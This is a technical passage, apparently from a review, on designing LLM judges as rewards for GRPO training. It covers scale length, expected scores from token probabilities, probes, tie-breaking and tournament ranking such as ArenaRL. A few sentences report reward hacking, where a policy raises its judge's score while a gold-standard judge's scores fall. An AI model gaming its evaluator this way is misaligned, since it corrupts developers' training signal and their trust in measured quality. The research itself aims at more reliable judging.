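- The intraclass correlation penalizes general leniency, which GRPO ignores.

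The best scale also depended on the task. On MT-Bench, whose open-ended questions come closest to the tasks in this kind of training, agreement was highest on the 0–10 scale (0.570, against 0.517 on 0–5 and 0.470 on 0–100), though with only 25 items. Li and colleagues also measured each judge's consistency across the three scales. It averaged about 0.95 for toxicity but 0.74 for MT-Bench, which shows that changing the scale on open-ended tasks affects how the judge rates answers as well as how finely it distinguishes them.

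*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) suggests that which numbers a scale uses can matter more than how long it is. The researchers combined different judges, prompts and scales to rate sentiment and toxicity, and compared the results with human ratings converted to a 1–7 scale. The average error exceeded half a point in 55 percent of the combinations that used a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 35 percent for 0–1 and 33 percent for 0–100. The two scales without negative numbers did about equally well despite their different ranges.

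### Numbers that span several tokens

Long scales and decimals cause a problem when a system needs the judge's probabilities and not just its rating. A rating from 1 to 5 is normally a single token, so the probabilities at that position show how likely each rating was. Ji, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification*, explain why this fails for decimals. A model writes 3.8 as the three tokens "3", "." and "8". The probability of the first token covers every number that begins with 3, so it is not the probability of 3.8. Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, also differ. One may split 3.85 into "3", "." and "85", while another may also separate the 8 from the 5.

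For example, suppose a judge assigns equal probability to 7.9 and 8.1. Its average rating is 8.0, and its uncertainty is small. But the first token is equally likely to be a 7 or an 8, so a system that uses only the first token would calculate an average of 7.5 and a spread of a whole point.

Whole numbers have the same problem if the tokenizer splits them into digits. On a 1–10 scale, the token "1" could then be the worst rating or the start of the best one. On a 1–100 scale, the probability of an 85 is:

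**P(85) = P(first token is 8) × P(next token is 5, given that the first was 8)**

If the judge writes 85 one digit at a time, the system can read the probability of each second digit after the 8, which covers ratings from 80 to 89. It can't read the probabilities that would have followed a 7, because the judge didn't write one. Getting the full distribution would take an extra calculation for each of the other possible first digits. A parser that reads only the finished number doesn't need this distribution.

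### Letter grades

Kwok and colleagues avoid the problem with a scale of 20 single letters. A is the best grade and T the worst, according to the documentation of msgflux, a software library that implements their method. Each letter stands for a number, so the system can still calculate an average. Twenty was a practical limit for their main judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, because its interface returns probabilities for at most 20 tokens at each position.

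They tested the effect of granularity, the number of grades, on Terminal-Bench, where the judge has to give a successful attempt at a task a higher score than a failed one. All the scores were expected scores. Accuracy rose from 73.1 percent at a granularity of 1 to 77.5 percent at 20. They also divided the average gap between successful and failed attempts by the standard deviation of that gap. This signal-to-noise ratio rose only slightly:

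| Granularity | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.775 |
| 4 | 0.786 |
| 16 | 0.797 |
| 20 | 0.799 |

If the gaps were normally distributed, this increase would raise accuracy by less than one percentage point, so most of the 4.4-point gain probably comes from something else, such as broken ties.

The lowest setting, a granularity of 1, is also hard to interpret. On a scale with only one grade, every attempt would get the same score, and accuracy could not be 73.1 percent. Elsewhere in the paper, Kwok and colleagues say the experiment increased the number of token probabilities they extract. A granularity of 1 may therefore mean that they kept only the most likely grade, in which case some of the gain comes from using more probabilities rather than from offering more grades.

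The example of the slow database query separates the two effects better. With expected scores, going from five grades to 20 raised the number of runs that favoured the successful attempt from 69 to 77 out of 100. Neither version produced any ties, so breaking ties can't explain the eight extra correct results. But a difference of eight between two sets of 100 runs could be chance, and this is only one pair of attempts.

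Kwok and colleagues think that extra grades let a judge record its existing assessment of an answer more precisely, but don't give it new information about the answer. This fits the results for the twelve judges above. If the assessment is vague, extra grades add little.

The choice of judge may matter as much as the scale. GPT-5.5, using whole-number scores from 1 to 10, gave tied scores in 10.9 percent of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, compared with about 27 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

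### Describing each point

If a scale doesn't describe each rating, the difference between a 7 and an 8 is up to the judge. Written descriptions give the numbers a fixed meaning, at least in principle. They can also determine where ratings cluster, as in the helpfulness task, where the top rating was reserved for perfect answers.

Girrbach and colleagues' prompts show how a longer scale can divide a crowded rating. The ten-point prompt spreads the good but imperfect answers that would get a 4 out of 5 over several ratings:

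- A 6 may lack completeness, clarity or depth.
- A 7 may have minor issues in depth, precision or nuance.
- An 8 may only miss slight refinements.
- A 9 has only negligible flaws.

A longer scale with a description for each point gives the judge a basis for scoring answers differently when they would otherwise tie. But the descriptions are similar, and a judge could easily label the same flaw slight in one run and negligible in another.

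Yamauchi and colleagues measured how much such instructions help on BiGGen-Bench, where human-written criteria for each task named the quality to assess and described each rating from 1 to 5. Without the criteria, the correlation with human scores fell from 0.666 to 0.591 for GPT-4o and from 0.641 to 0.555 for Llama-3.1-70B. Removing a reference answer instead lowered the correlations less, to 0.638 and 0.581.

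Most of that benefit did not depend on describing every point. When Yamauchi and colleagues kept the named quality but described only ratings 1 and 5, the judges agreed with people at least as well as when all five ratings had descriptions, and their consistency stayed high. Kwok and colleagues' prompt similarly explains only three of its 20 grades (incorrect, borderline and correct).

This result may overstate how well short descriptions would work in reinforcement learning. BiGGen-Bench contains answers of very different quality, and a judge can rate many of them by knowing what the best and worst look like. The answers in a GRPO group may all be good, in which case the judge has to choose between neighbouring ratings near the top of the scale. Descriptions of those ratings could be more useful then, but the benefit would barely show in a correlation across the whole benchmark.

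## Scores weighted by token probability

A judge assigns a probability to every rating it could write, and these probabilities can be used to get finer scores without a longer scale. The expected score is the average of the ratings weighted by their probabilities, so it can separate answers that would all get an 8. It usually needs no extra judge calls, and several studies found that it orders answers better than whole-number ratings do. It is much less certain whether it also trains better policies.

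### Calculating the expected score

The system looks at the position where the judge is about to write its rating and reads the probability of each valid rating. It then divides each probability by their sum and takes the weighted average:

**P(k) = p_k / (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_K)**

**expected score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + K × P(K)**

Here p_k is the probability that the judge gives to rating k among all the tokens it could write next. The division keeps the score from being lowered by probability on tokens that are not ratings, such as a space or the first word of a sentence. Suppose the judge gives 54 percent to an 8, 36 percent to a 7 and 10 percent to other tokens. The plain weighted sum is 6.84, which is lower than either rating. Dividing by 0.9, the total probability of the two ratings, gives them weights of 60 and 40 percent and an expected score of 7.6.

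*TrustJudge*, by Wang and colleagues, criticizes earlier methods for omitting normalization. With four judges, its scores contradicted the judge's pairwise comparisons 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points less often than unnormalized sums did. However, its printed formula applies the exponential function to the probabilities, while the text describes applying it to logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities. On a 1–5 scale, the printed formula would turn a 5 with probability 1 into an expected score of about 3.5.

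For the eight made-up answers from the first section, the modal score is always 8, so GRPO learns nothing from them. The expected scores give every answer a different advantage:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 7.6 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 8.0 | 8.1 | 8.2 | 8.3 | 8.4 |
| Advantage from modal scores | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage from expected scores | −1.75 | −0.95 | −0.55 | −0.15 | +0.25 | +0.65 | +1.05 | +1.45 |

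### From G-EVAL to a reward

In 2023, Liu and colleagues used expected scores in *G-EVAL* to rate summaries and chatbot replies. The judge first reads a description of the task and of one quality, such as coherence, and writes a list of evaluation steps. These steps become part of the prompt for every text, and the judge fills in a form with space only for a score. Because the judge writes the steps before it receives any text to rate, they don't commit it to an assessment of any particular summary.

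GPT-4's token probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu and colleagues estimated them from 20 sampled ratings per text, while for GPT-3.5 they used the actual probabilities. On summaries, weighting the scores by probability raised the average rank correlation with human ratings from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5, but only from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4.

Liu and colleagues also found that GPT-4 scored GPT-3.5's summaries higher than human-written ones, even when human readers preferred the human-written ones. Weighting by probability does not remove this bias, which they warned could reinforce itself if the scores were used as a reward for training.

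*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) used expected scores as rewards. In its method, direct-RLAIF (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a judge rates each answer from 1 to 10. The system calculates the expected score and rescales it to run from −1 to 1, so a 7.6 becomes about 0.47 if the rescaling is linear. The rescaling would have no effect in GRPO, because shifting or stretching all the rewards leaves the advantages unchanged. Lee and colleagues used a form of REINFORCE with a value model, where the size of the reward does affect the size of the update.

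The policy and the judge were both PaLM 2 XS, a small Google model. Human evaluators preferred the trained policy's summaries to the starting model's 74 percent of the time, and its replies in helpful dialogue 66 percent of the time. In the dialogue test, the judge and the starting policy were exactly the same model.

Lee and colleagues also trained a summarizer in the more usual way, using a separate reward model trained on comparisons made by a judge of the same size. Evaluators preferred direct-RLAIF's summaries in 60 percent of head-to-head comparisons. Lee and colleagues think this is probably because direct-RLAIF uses the judge's scores directly as rewards, while a separate reward model becomes less accurate as the policy's writing drifts from that model's training examples. They did not train a policy on whole-number ratings, so their results show that an expected score can work as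 a reward but not that it works better than an integer.

### What an average keeps and loses

*TrustJudge* justifies expected scores with a theorem that two different probability distributions can have the same discrete score but different expected scores. The expected score can therefore preserve a distinction that the discrete score loses, as it does for answers A and H, which have the same modal score. The theorem proves only that such cases exist, not that the answer with the higher expected score is better.

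The expected score also loses information. A judge that is certain of a 5 and a judge that is evenly split between a 1 and a 9 both have an expected score of 5, so an answer that may be either excellent or unacceptable scores the same as one that is reliably mediocre. Patel and colleagues found such splits in their noise measurements.

A developer who wants to discourage gambles can subtract a penalty for the risk of a low rating. Wang and colleagues tested one such score in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*:

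**risk-averse score = expected score − √(average squared shortfall below the expected score)**

The certain 5 has no shortfall, so it keeps its score. The even split falls short by 4 points half of the time, so its penalty is √8, or about 2.8, and its score drops to 2.2. On pairs of answers with a known winner, the penalty changed the accuracy of GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B by between −0.1 and +0.6 points. The penalty seems to matter little for ordinary pairs, though it could matter more for prompts with strict requirements.

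### Accuracy on pairs of answers

The same study compared the most likely value of a judge's judgment with its expected value. Wang and colleagues tested four judges on 2,985 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and on 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench on which the human raters were unanimous. The judges rated answers from 1 to 9, separately or in pairs, or picked the better one, both with and without first writing a brief explanation. A tie counted as half correct. The expected value was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons.

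The table gives the results on RewardBench when the judge rated each answer separately:

| Judge | Explanation first, modal score | Explanation first, expected score | Rating only, modal score | Rating only, expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 87.4% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 72.7% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4% | 63.8% | 62.7% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3% | 64.6% | 66.0% | 75.2% |

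Nearly all of the gain comes from breaking ties. Without an explanation, GPT-4o's modal scores tied on 17 percent of the pairs, and the expected scores ordered 72 percent of those correctly. Random guessing would have ordered about 50 percent correctly, so tie-breaking accounts for about 3.7 points of GPT-4o's 4-point gain. Llama's modal scores tied on 35 percent of the pairs, and its expected scores ordered 69 percent of those correctly, which accounts for about 6.7 points of its 7.1-point gain.

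These figures also suggest that expected scores would give GRPO a better signal. With groups of two answers, replacing GPT-4o's modal scores with expected scores would increase the average push towards the better answer by 12 percent and the random variation in that push by 7 percent. For Llama, the increases would be 32 and 20 percent. The ratio of push to variation would improve for both judges, whereas moving from a five-point to a ten-point scale improved it for Llama3 70B but not for Qwen3 32B. The benefit in training may be smaller, however, because RewardBench pairs probably differ more clearly than two answers from one policy.

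### Yes-or-no probabilities and probes

Girrbach and colleagues compared expected scores with two other ways of getting a fine-grained score from a judge's internal workings. The first is to ask the judge whether the answer is good and use the probability of "yes" as the score. The second is to use a probe, a small classifier whose input is the judge's activations, the numbers the judge computes to predict its next token. The researchers trained the probes on pairs of better and worse answers, using activations from the position where the judge would write its rating.

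The table gives average accuracy on ten collections of answer pairs. The researchers broke ties in the written ratings at random, so a tie counted as half correct on average.

| Judge | Written 1–10 rating | Expected score | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | – |
| Phi-4 14B | 74% | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
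| Prometheus-v2 7B | 66% | 0% | 7% | 73% |

(The probes in the table learned from the Tülu preference data.)

Expected scores improved three of the five judges by about four to six points. Part of this gain may come from a difference in prompts, because the judges wrote feedback before the 1–10 rating but gave only a number for the expected score. The improvement was larger when the judges ranked 22 models' answers to one prompt. The rank correlation with GPT-5-Mini's order rose from 0.30 to 0.45 for Llama and from 0.40 to 0.48 for Selene, but only from 0.38 to 0.42 for Phi-4.

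The expected scores did not predict individual human or GPT-4 ratings better than the written ratings did. For the same three judges, the average correlations were 0.59 to 0.64 for expected scores and 0.59 to 0.63 for written ratings. This is less of a drawback for GRPO, which needs the right order and spacing of scores within a group, not scores comparable across prompts.

Most yes-or-no probabilities were close to 0 or 1. That does little harm when the scores are used only to rank two answers, but it distorts GRPO's advantages, which depend on the gaps between scores. If a group's answers have probabilities of 0.999, 0.99 and 0.60, the first two receive almost the same advantage, even though the first is ten times less likely to be bad by the judge's estimate. Using the logarithm of the odds instead of the probability would separate their advantages more.

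Probes can work when a judge's output probabilities do not, but they need training examples and access to the model's internals, so they are closer to a small trained reward model than to a prompted judge. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found an even larger gap between probes and output probabilities when the judge checked one criterion at a time. With Qwen3-1.7B on science questions, agreement with GPT-4o's verdicts (measured by macro-F1, where 1 is perfect) was 0.44 for written verdicts, 0.45 for yes-or-no probabilities and 0.84 for a probe. The probe had an advantage because it was trained on GPT-4o's verdicts.

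### When a tie counts as an error

On Terminal-Bench, Kwok and colleagues found that a single expected score from Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked the successful attempt above the failed one in 74.7 percent of comparisons and never produced a tie. This was about as accurate as averaging 16 whole-number ratings. Averaging 16 expected scores raised the accuracy to 77.5 percent.

But this measure counts every tie as an error, so a method that never ties has an advantage even if it breaks ties at random. Averages of sixteen integer ratings still tied in 5.5 percent of comparisons. Breaking those ties at random would add almost three points and bring the averaged integers about level with the averaged expected scores.

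Splitting ties at random also removes the benefit of expected scores in a test with GPT-5.5. Because GPT-5.5's public interface does not reveal token probabilities, Kwok and colleagues had it analyse each pair of attempts, then gave its analysis to Gemini 2.5 Flash and calculated expected scores from Gemini's probabilities. These scores were 80.1 percent accurate, compared with 74.9 percent for GPT-5.5's own whole-number scores. But GPT-5.5's scores tied in 10.9 percent of comparisons, and splitting those ties at random would raise their accuracy to about 80.4 percent. For GRPO, the whole-number scores might even be slightly better here, because a tie adds less noise than a guess.

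The difference was larger on videos of robots. Using the same vision model, Kwok and colleagues found that whole-number scores correctly identified the robot that had made more progress in 70.8 percent of pairs. A single expected score was correct in 81.5 percent, and the average of eight expected scores was correct in 87.4 percent. Ties may explain part of this gap too, but could explain all of it only if more than a fifth of the pairs tied.

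### Reasoning before the rating

Expected scores help less when the judge reasons in writing first, because this narrows the spread of its probabilities. In Wang and colleagues' study, which used a nine-point scale, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's probabilities was 0.82 points when it gave only a rating and 0.31 points when it wrote an explanation first. Llama's fell from 0.81 to 0.48.

When a judge writes an analysis before scoring, the uncertainty shifts to which analysis it writes. Suppose it writes a favourable analysis 60 percent of the time and then puts 95 percent on an 8 and 5 percent on a 7. The other 40 percent of the time, it writes a critical analysis and reverses those probabilities. The average over many calls is 7.59, but the expected score in any one call is either 7.95 or 7.05, depending on the analysis. To recover the average, the system has to sample several analyses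 and average their expected scores, which takes as much compute as repeating the ratings.

Another option is to make the judge always write its most likely analysis. Ji and colleagues do this because more random sampling sometimes changed the analysis and therefore the score. The resulting score is repeatable, but it ignores every other analysis the judge might have written.

The judge can also skip the reasoning. Across the four judges in the RewardBench table, this raised average accuracy by 6.5 points for expected scores but only 1.4 points for modal scores. However, the explanations in that test were brief, and the judges were not trained to reason at length. Small judges also needed explanations to pick the better of two answers. Without one, the accuracy of Prometheus-2-7B on MT-Bench fell from 75.4 to 33.4 percent. For answers that are difficult to judge, the better judgment from reasoning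 could matter more than a wider spread of probabilities.

### When the probabilities are unusable

Some judges do not start their reply with a rating, even when the prompt asks only for a rating. For this reason, Prometheus, a model trained specifically for judging, scored zero with expected scores in Girrbach and colleagues' test, although it could still produce useful ratings in the format it had learned.

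Renormalizing can hide this failure. If the valid ratings have a total probability of 0.1 percent, dividing by that total still produces an ordinary-looking score, but the score comes from tokens the judge was almost certain not to write. A training run should therefore record the total probability of the valid ratings before the division and flag it when it is low.

Reading the probabilities at the wrong position causes a similar problem. A language model calculates the probabilities for each token at the position just before it. Ji and colleagues' judge writes its scores in a block of structured text after an analysis of varying length, so their program finds the character where each score begins and converts its location to a token position. If the program were off by one token, it could read the probabilities for a quotation mark or a comma and still calculate a score from them.

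A judge's probabilities can also be misleading when it follows the format. Qwen3 14B's expected scores ordered only 64 percent of pairs correctly, ten percentage points fewer than its written ratings. In the test with 22 answers per prompt, their rank correlation with GPT-5-Mini's order was −0.15, so as a reward they would have pushed the policy slightly in the wrong direction. A probe on the model's activations reached a correlation of 0.46, so the model did contain better information. Girrbach and colleagues attribute the failure to poor calibration, meaning the probabilities do not match how good the answers are. The scores alone would not reveal this, so developers need to test a judge's expected scores on answers of known quality before training with them.

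Many commercial models do not provide token probabilities; Kwok and colleagues name GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 as examples. The simplest substitute is to average sampled ratings, as in *G-EVAL*, though it takes many calls to match the precision of one set of probabilities. Passing the commercial model's analysis to an open judge takes only one extra call, but the final score then also reflects the open judge's assessment.

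### Training a judge to produce better expected scores

Instead of hoping that a judge's probabilities are meaningful, developers can train them to be. Ji and colleagues did this for a judge that rates proposed steps in mathematical proofs written for Lean 4, a program that checks proofs. Experts gave each step three scores from 1.0 to 5.0, for its logic, its fit with the current state of the proof and its clarity. The judge learned to write an analysis and whole-number scores, while a second term in the training objective penalized the distance between its expected scores and the experts' scores:

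**loss = text loss + 0.5 × average of (expected score − expert score)²**

For example, if an expert gives a 3.6, the text contains a 4, but the judge can satisfy the second term by putting 60 percent probability on 4 and 40 percent on 3.

On 400 held-out examples, the judge ranked a correct step above a flawed one 84.6 percent of the time. A judge trained only on the text, with the integers it wrote used as scores, reached 78.5 percent. A conventional reward model, which directly outputs a decimal, reached 81.2 percent.

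The comparison changes both the judge's training and how its score is read. For logic scores, the average squared error fell from 0.485 to 0.334. Rounding to whole numbers normally adds only about 0.08 to this error, so the extra training probably made the judge more accurate as well. Calculating expected scores from the judge that learned from text alone would have separated the two effects. Ji and colleagues used neither judge to train a policy.

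### Evidence from training policies

Kwok and colleagues did train policies with expected scores, but as an addition to an automatic check. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with GRPO and groups of 16 answers:

**reward = correctness + format + 0.1 × reasoning score**

Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the reasoning score by comparing the answers' reasoning and assigning expected scores. This score was meant to help the model learn from groups in which every answer is wrong and therefore gets the same correctness reward. Averaged over three runs, training with the reasoning score reached the same accuracy in about 10 percent fewer steps than training with only the correctness and format rewards.

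The weight of 0.1 keeps the judge's influence small when a group has both right and wrong answers. If every answer is wrong and has the same format, only the reasoning scores differ, and GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation cancels the 0.1. The judge's scores alone then determine the advantages, so its mistakes matter most in the groups where it is supposed to help.

In a second experiment, a policy trained with expected scores for a simulated robot's progress had a final success rate of 76 percent, compared with 69 percent for a policy rewarded for success alone. With the success-only reward, training took about 1.8 times as many steps to reach the same success rate. Neither experiment included a policy trained with the same judge's integer scores, so the gains may come from having a judge at all.

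Xie and colleagues come closer to comparing two ways of reading a judge. They used GRPO to train one policy with a 1.7-billion-parameter probe as the judge and another with an 8-billion-parameter model that wrote its verdicts. The policy's checklist score rose from 0.232 to 0.643 with the probe and to 0.594 with the larger judge, which took 10.7 times as much computing time. But the judges also differed in size and training, and the smaller one used a probe rather than an expected score.

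None of these studies trains one policy on integer ratings and another on expected scores from the same judge with the same prompt. The Direct Preference Optimization experiment in *TrustJudge* doesn't isolate the effect of expected scores, because it changed the length of the scale at the same time. A fair test would also include averages of sampled ratings. People or a separate judge would have to evaluate the policies, since a policy trained on expected scores will do well on them.

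### Small shifts in confidence

A continuous score also varies for reasons unrelated to quality. Suppose a judge considers eight answers equally good and gives each an 8, but the probability it assigns to a 9 happens to vary from 1 to 8 percent. The expected scores then run from 8.01 to 8.08, and GRPO turns them into advantages from −1.53 to +1.53. With modal scores, the answers would tie and the policy would correctly learn nothing from the group.

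Sampled ratings have the same problem. In this group they would all tie 69 percent of the time, and otherwise one or more answers would get a 9 by chance. An answer's sampled ratings average out to its expected score, so a policy that learns from many of them gets roughly the same push towards whatever raises the judge's confidence, but with more noise. Switching from sampled ratings to expected scores therefore adds little new risk. The objection is stronger when expected scores replace modal ones, because a modal score ignores any shift too small to change the most likely rating.

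The smallest informative difference in expected score depends on the judge. Wang and colleagues looked at pairs of answers whose expected scores rounded to the same whole number. On the nine-point scale, GPT-4o's expected scores still ordered 67 percent of these pairs correctly, so differences of less than a point were informative. On a 99-point scale, where such differences are tiny, GPT-4o's scores ordered 53 percent correctly, hardly better than chance, while Llama-3.1-8B's ordered 61 percent correctly. Such close pairs made up only 3 percent of the total for GPT-4o and 7 percent for Llama, but they could be much more common among answers from a single policy.

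Reinforcement learning adds the further risk that the policy will find wording that makes the judge more confident without improving the answer. In their study of judges in post-training, Liu and colleagues used expected scores as rewards. When the judges did not reason before rating, the policy's reward kept rising during training while its scores from a separate gold-standard judge began to fall. A finer reward therefore does not prevent a policy from exploiting its judge. Expected scores may not have caused the problem, however, since the study had no matching run with integer scores and earlier work had found the same pattern with ordinary reward models.

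Treating very small differences as ties can limit the damage. *TrustJudge* does this for pairs of answers by setting a tolerance, and in its tests a small tolerance worked better than none. Rounding the scores before GRPO is less reliable. Rounded to one decimal place, the scores from 8.01 to 8.08 become four 8.0s and four 8.1s, which division by the standard deviation turns into advantages of −1 and +1.

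A larger constant ε in GRPO's formula works more smoothly. Raising ε from one millionth to 0.1 shrinks this group's advantages to between −0.28 and +0.28. The advantages of answers A to H, whose expected scores are further apart, still range from −1.25 to +1.04. The best ε depends on the smallest difference the judge can reliably detect. Developers can estimate that difference by checking how often the judge orders close pairs correctly.

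## Breaking ties by comparing answers

An expected score is still a rating of one answer on its own. Pairwise judging, in which the judge picks the better of two answers, can reveal differences that separate ratings miss. However, the judge may pick a winner when the answers are equally good, and GRPO then trains the policy on that choice.

### What a tie-breaker adds

The simplest way to break a tie is at random. In a group rated 6, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9 and 10, GRPO gives the four 8s an advantage of zero. If a program put the 8s in random order and used the ranks of all eight answers as rewards, the 8s would get advantages of +0.65, +0.22, −0.22 and −0.65. Over many groups these advantages average out to zero, so the policy learns nothing from them, but they make every update noisier.

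A program can also break ties with a second signal, such as the length of the answers or the judge's token probabilities. This adds information only about what the signal measures, so if the shorter answer wins every tie, training will make answers shorter.

A side-by-side comparison adds a new judgment of quality, unlike methods that only rearrange existing ratings. *GOPO* (2026), for example, converts scores into ranks, which gives no new evidence about which of two answers rated 8 is better. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models that learn from the differences between existing scores instead of the scores themselves. Taking differences cancels any error that affects all answers to a prompt equally, but it can increase random error, so neither approach is always better. GRPO already cancels that shared error by subtracting the group mean.

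### TrustJudge's two rules

A judge may favour whichever answer it reads first. A system can guard against this by comparing each pair in both orders and recording a tie when the two verdicts disagree. *TrustJudge*, by Wang and colleagues, gives two rules for breaking these ties.

The first rule uses perplexity, which measures how improbable a piece of text is under a model. The program calculates perplexity for each order of the two answers and keeps the verdict from the order with the lower value. The paper's algorithm uses the perplexity of the answers' text, while its theoretical argument uses that of the judge's written reasons. Neither directly measures quality, yet perplexity alone decides the winner if a judge always picks the first answer.

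The second rule adds up the judge's probabilities for each verdict across the two orders. Suppose that when A comes first, the judge gives A a 55 percent chance of winning and B 30 percent, and when B comes first, it gives A 40 percent and B 50 percent. The separate verdicts disagree, but A's total is 95 and B's is 80, so A wins. A preference for the first position helps each answer once, so it largely cancels. The result can still be a tie if the tie verdict has the highest total.

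Wang and colleagues tested the rules on sets of four answers. A set counts as inconsistent if A beats B and B beats C but A does not beat C, or if A ties with B and B ties with C but A and C do not tie.

| Judge | Inconsistent sets, disagreements kept as ties | Perplexity rule | Probability rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.3% | 6.6% | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.2% | 2.2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14.0% | 4.8% | 6.3% |
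| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 4.5% | 2.8% |

These reductions may be less impressive than they look, because most of the original inconsistencies involved ties, and some of those ties may have been reasonable. Suppose three answers deserve 8.3, 8.0 and 7.7, and a judge can detect only gaps of more than half a point. It will correctly prefer the first answer to the third and call the other two pairs ties, and the test counts this combination as a contradiction. Breaking those two ties by coin toss would remove the contradiction three times out of four, although coin tosses would also create new cycles among answers that had all tied.

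Accuracy, measured as agreement with human-checked verdicts, is a better test. With the probability rule, it rose from 75.7 to 81.7 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, from 78.7 to 81.5 percent for GPT-4o and from 80.4 to 81.6 percent for Llama-3.1-70B. But a tie counts as an error whenever the reference has a winner, so even random tie-breaking can raise accuracy. For Llama-3.1-70B, replacing wrong ties with coin tosses on 2.4 percent of pairs would produce the same gain. The training experiment in *TrustJudge* used scores, so it doesn't show whether either rule leads to a better policy.

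### How ArenaRL ranks a group

After finding how noisy separate ratings of their agents' work could be, Zhang and colleagues replaced them with a knockout tournament in ArenaRL. With a group of eight attempts at a task, it works as follows:

1. The policy writes one attempt by greedy decoding, which means always taking the most likely token. This attempt is the anchor. The policy writes the other seven with random sampling.
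2. The judge compares each of the seven with the anchor. It reads the user's request and both attempts, including their reasoning and use of tools, and gives each attempt a score. It then repeats the comparison in the opposite order, and the program adds the two scores for each attempt.
3. The program sorts the attempts by these scores to get a preliminary ranking, the seeding. The anchor's score is its average over the seven matches.
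4. The knockout rounds begin with seed 1 against seed 8, seed 2 against seed 7, and so on. The judge scores each match in both orders, and the loser drops out.
5. The winner of the final ranks first and the loser second. The losing semi-finalists take third and fourth place, and the first-round losers take fifth to eighth. Among attempts that went out in the same round, the one with the higher average match score ranks higher.
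6. The program converts each rank into a reward, counting the best rank as 0:

**reward = 1 − rank / (group size − 1)**

The eight rewards are evenly spaced from 1 to 0, and GRPO's formula turns them into advantages of +1.53, +1.09, +0.65, +0.22, −0.22, −0.65, −1.09 and −1.53.

Seeding reduces the influence of an unlucky draw. If the draw were random, the two best attempts would meet in the first round one time in seven. The loser could then finish no higher than fifth, so the second-best attempt would get a negative advantage. With seeding, the top two seeds can meet only in the final.

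ArenaRL also leaves no ties. If two attempts in a match have the same total score, the published algorithm advances the second listed, which in the first round is the one with the worse seed.

### Cost and results

Zhang and colleagues tested five tournament formats on Open-Travel, their set of 250 travel-planning requests. The policy was an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model first trained on example solutions. Each group had eight attempts. The win rate is the share of untied comparisons in which two evaluation judges preferred the policy's output to that of a strong commercial model.

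| Format | Matches per group | Judge calls per group | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | – | 16.4% |
| Anchor matches only | 7 | 14 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system (opponents with equal records meet) | 12 | 24 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 28 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 28 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 56 | 32.9% |

The seeded tournament did about as well as comparing all pairs, with half as many calls. The reduction grows with group size. For sixteen attempts, the tournament needs 60 calls, compared with 240 for all pairs. Anchor matches alone, which compare every attempt with the same opponent, produced more than two-thirds of the total gain.

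In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues compared ArenaRL with GRPO trained on separate ratings. They used groups of sixteen answers for Open-Travel and eight for Open-DeepResearch, which has 100 research requests.

| Training | Open-Travel win rate | Open-DeepResearch win rate | Valid answers on Open-DeepResearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 16.4% | 16.7% | 32% |
| GRPO | 16.4% | 25.2% | 17% |
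| ArenaRL | 41.8% | 64.3% | 99% |

The research win rates include only the requests for which the policy produced a valid answer. Many attempts filled the model's context before producing one. If every missing answer counted as a loss, the win rates would be about 64 percent for ArenaRL, 4 percent for GRPO and 5 percent for the policy before reinforcement learning. Much of ArenaRL's advantage on this task therefore comes from finishing more often, and a simple program could check whether an attempt finished without using a judge.

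The gap may also come from differences other than ranking. GRPO's judge saw only the final answer, while ArenaRL's also saw the reasoning and tool calls. ArenaRL also used 60 judge calls for each group of sixteen attempts. With that many calls, GRPO could have averaged almost four ratings per attempt, which would have made its rewards considerably less noisy. A fairer baseline would give the rating judge the whole attempt and the same number of calls.

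On writing tasks, where the judge's input contains no tool calls, the gap was smaller but still clear. ArenaRL averaged 80.3 points over three benchmarks, compared with 73.6 for GRPO and 72.2 for the starting policy.

The evaluation may favour ArenaRL too. One of the two evaluation judges on the agent tasks, Qwen3-Max, had also judged the training runs, and the evaluation used comparisons, as ArenaRL's training did. However, people agreed with the evaluation judges 73.9 percent of the time, so the gains probably do not come only from learning Qwen3-Max's preferences.

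### Other ways to compare

An alternative is to compare every pair of answers and use each answer's win rate as its reward. According to Zhang and colleagues, Pref-GRPO, a 2025 method for training image generators, does this. Comparing every pair in a group of eight takes 28 calls to the judge, or 56 if each pair is judged in both orders. A gap of 0.01 between two scores then affects the reward only if it changes which answer wins. But GRPO still divides the win rates by their standard deviation, so a group with few real differences can have large advantages.

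*Tournament Style RL* (2026) uses a fixed set of reference answers that the developers rank by quality before training. The judge compares each new answer with every reference, and the answer's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. With five references, a group of eight answers needs 40 judge calls. The method produced better results than existing methods on four subjective tasks with two policies, and people also preferred its outputs in blind comparisons.

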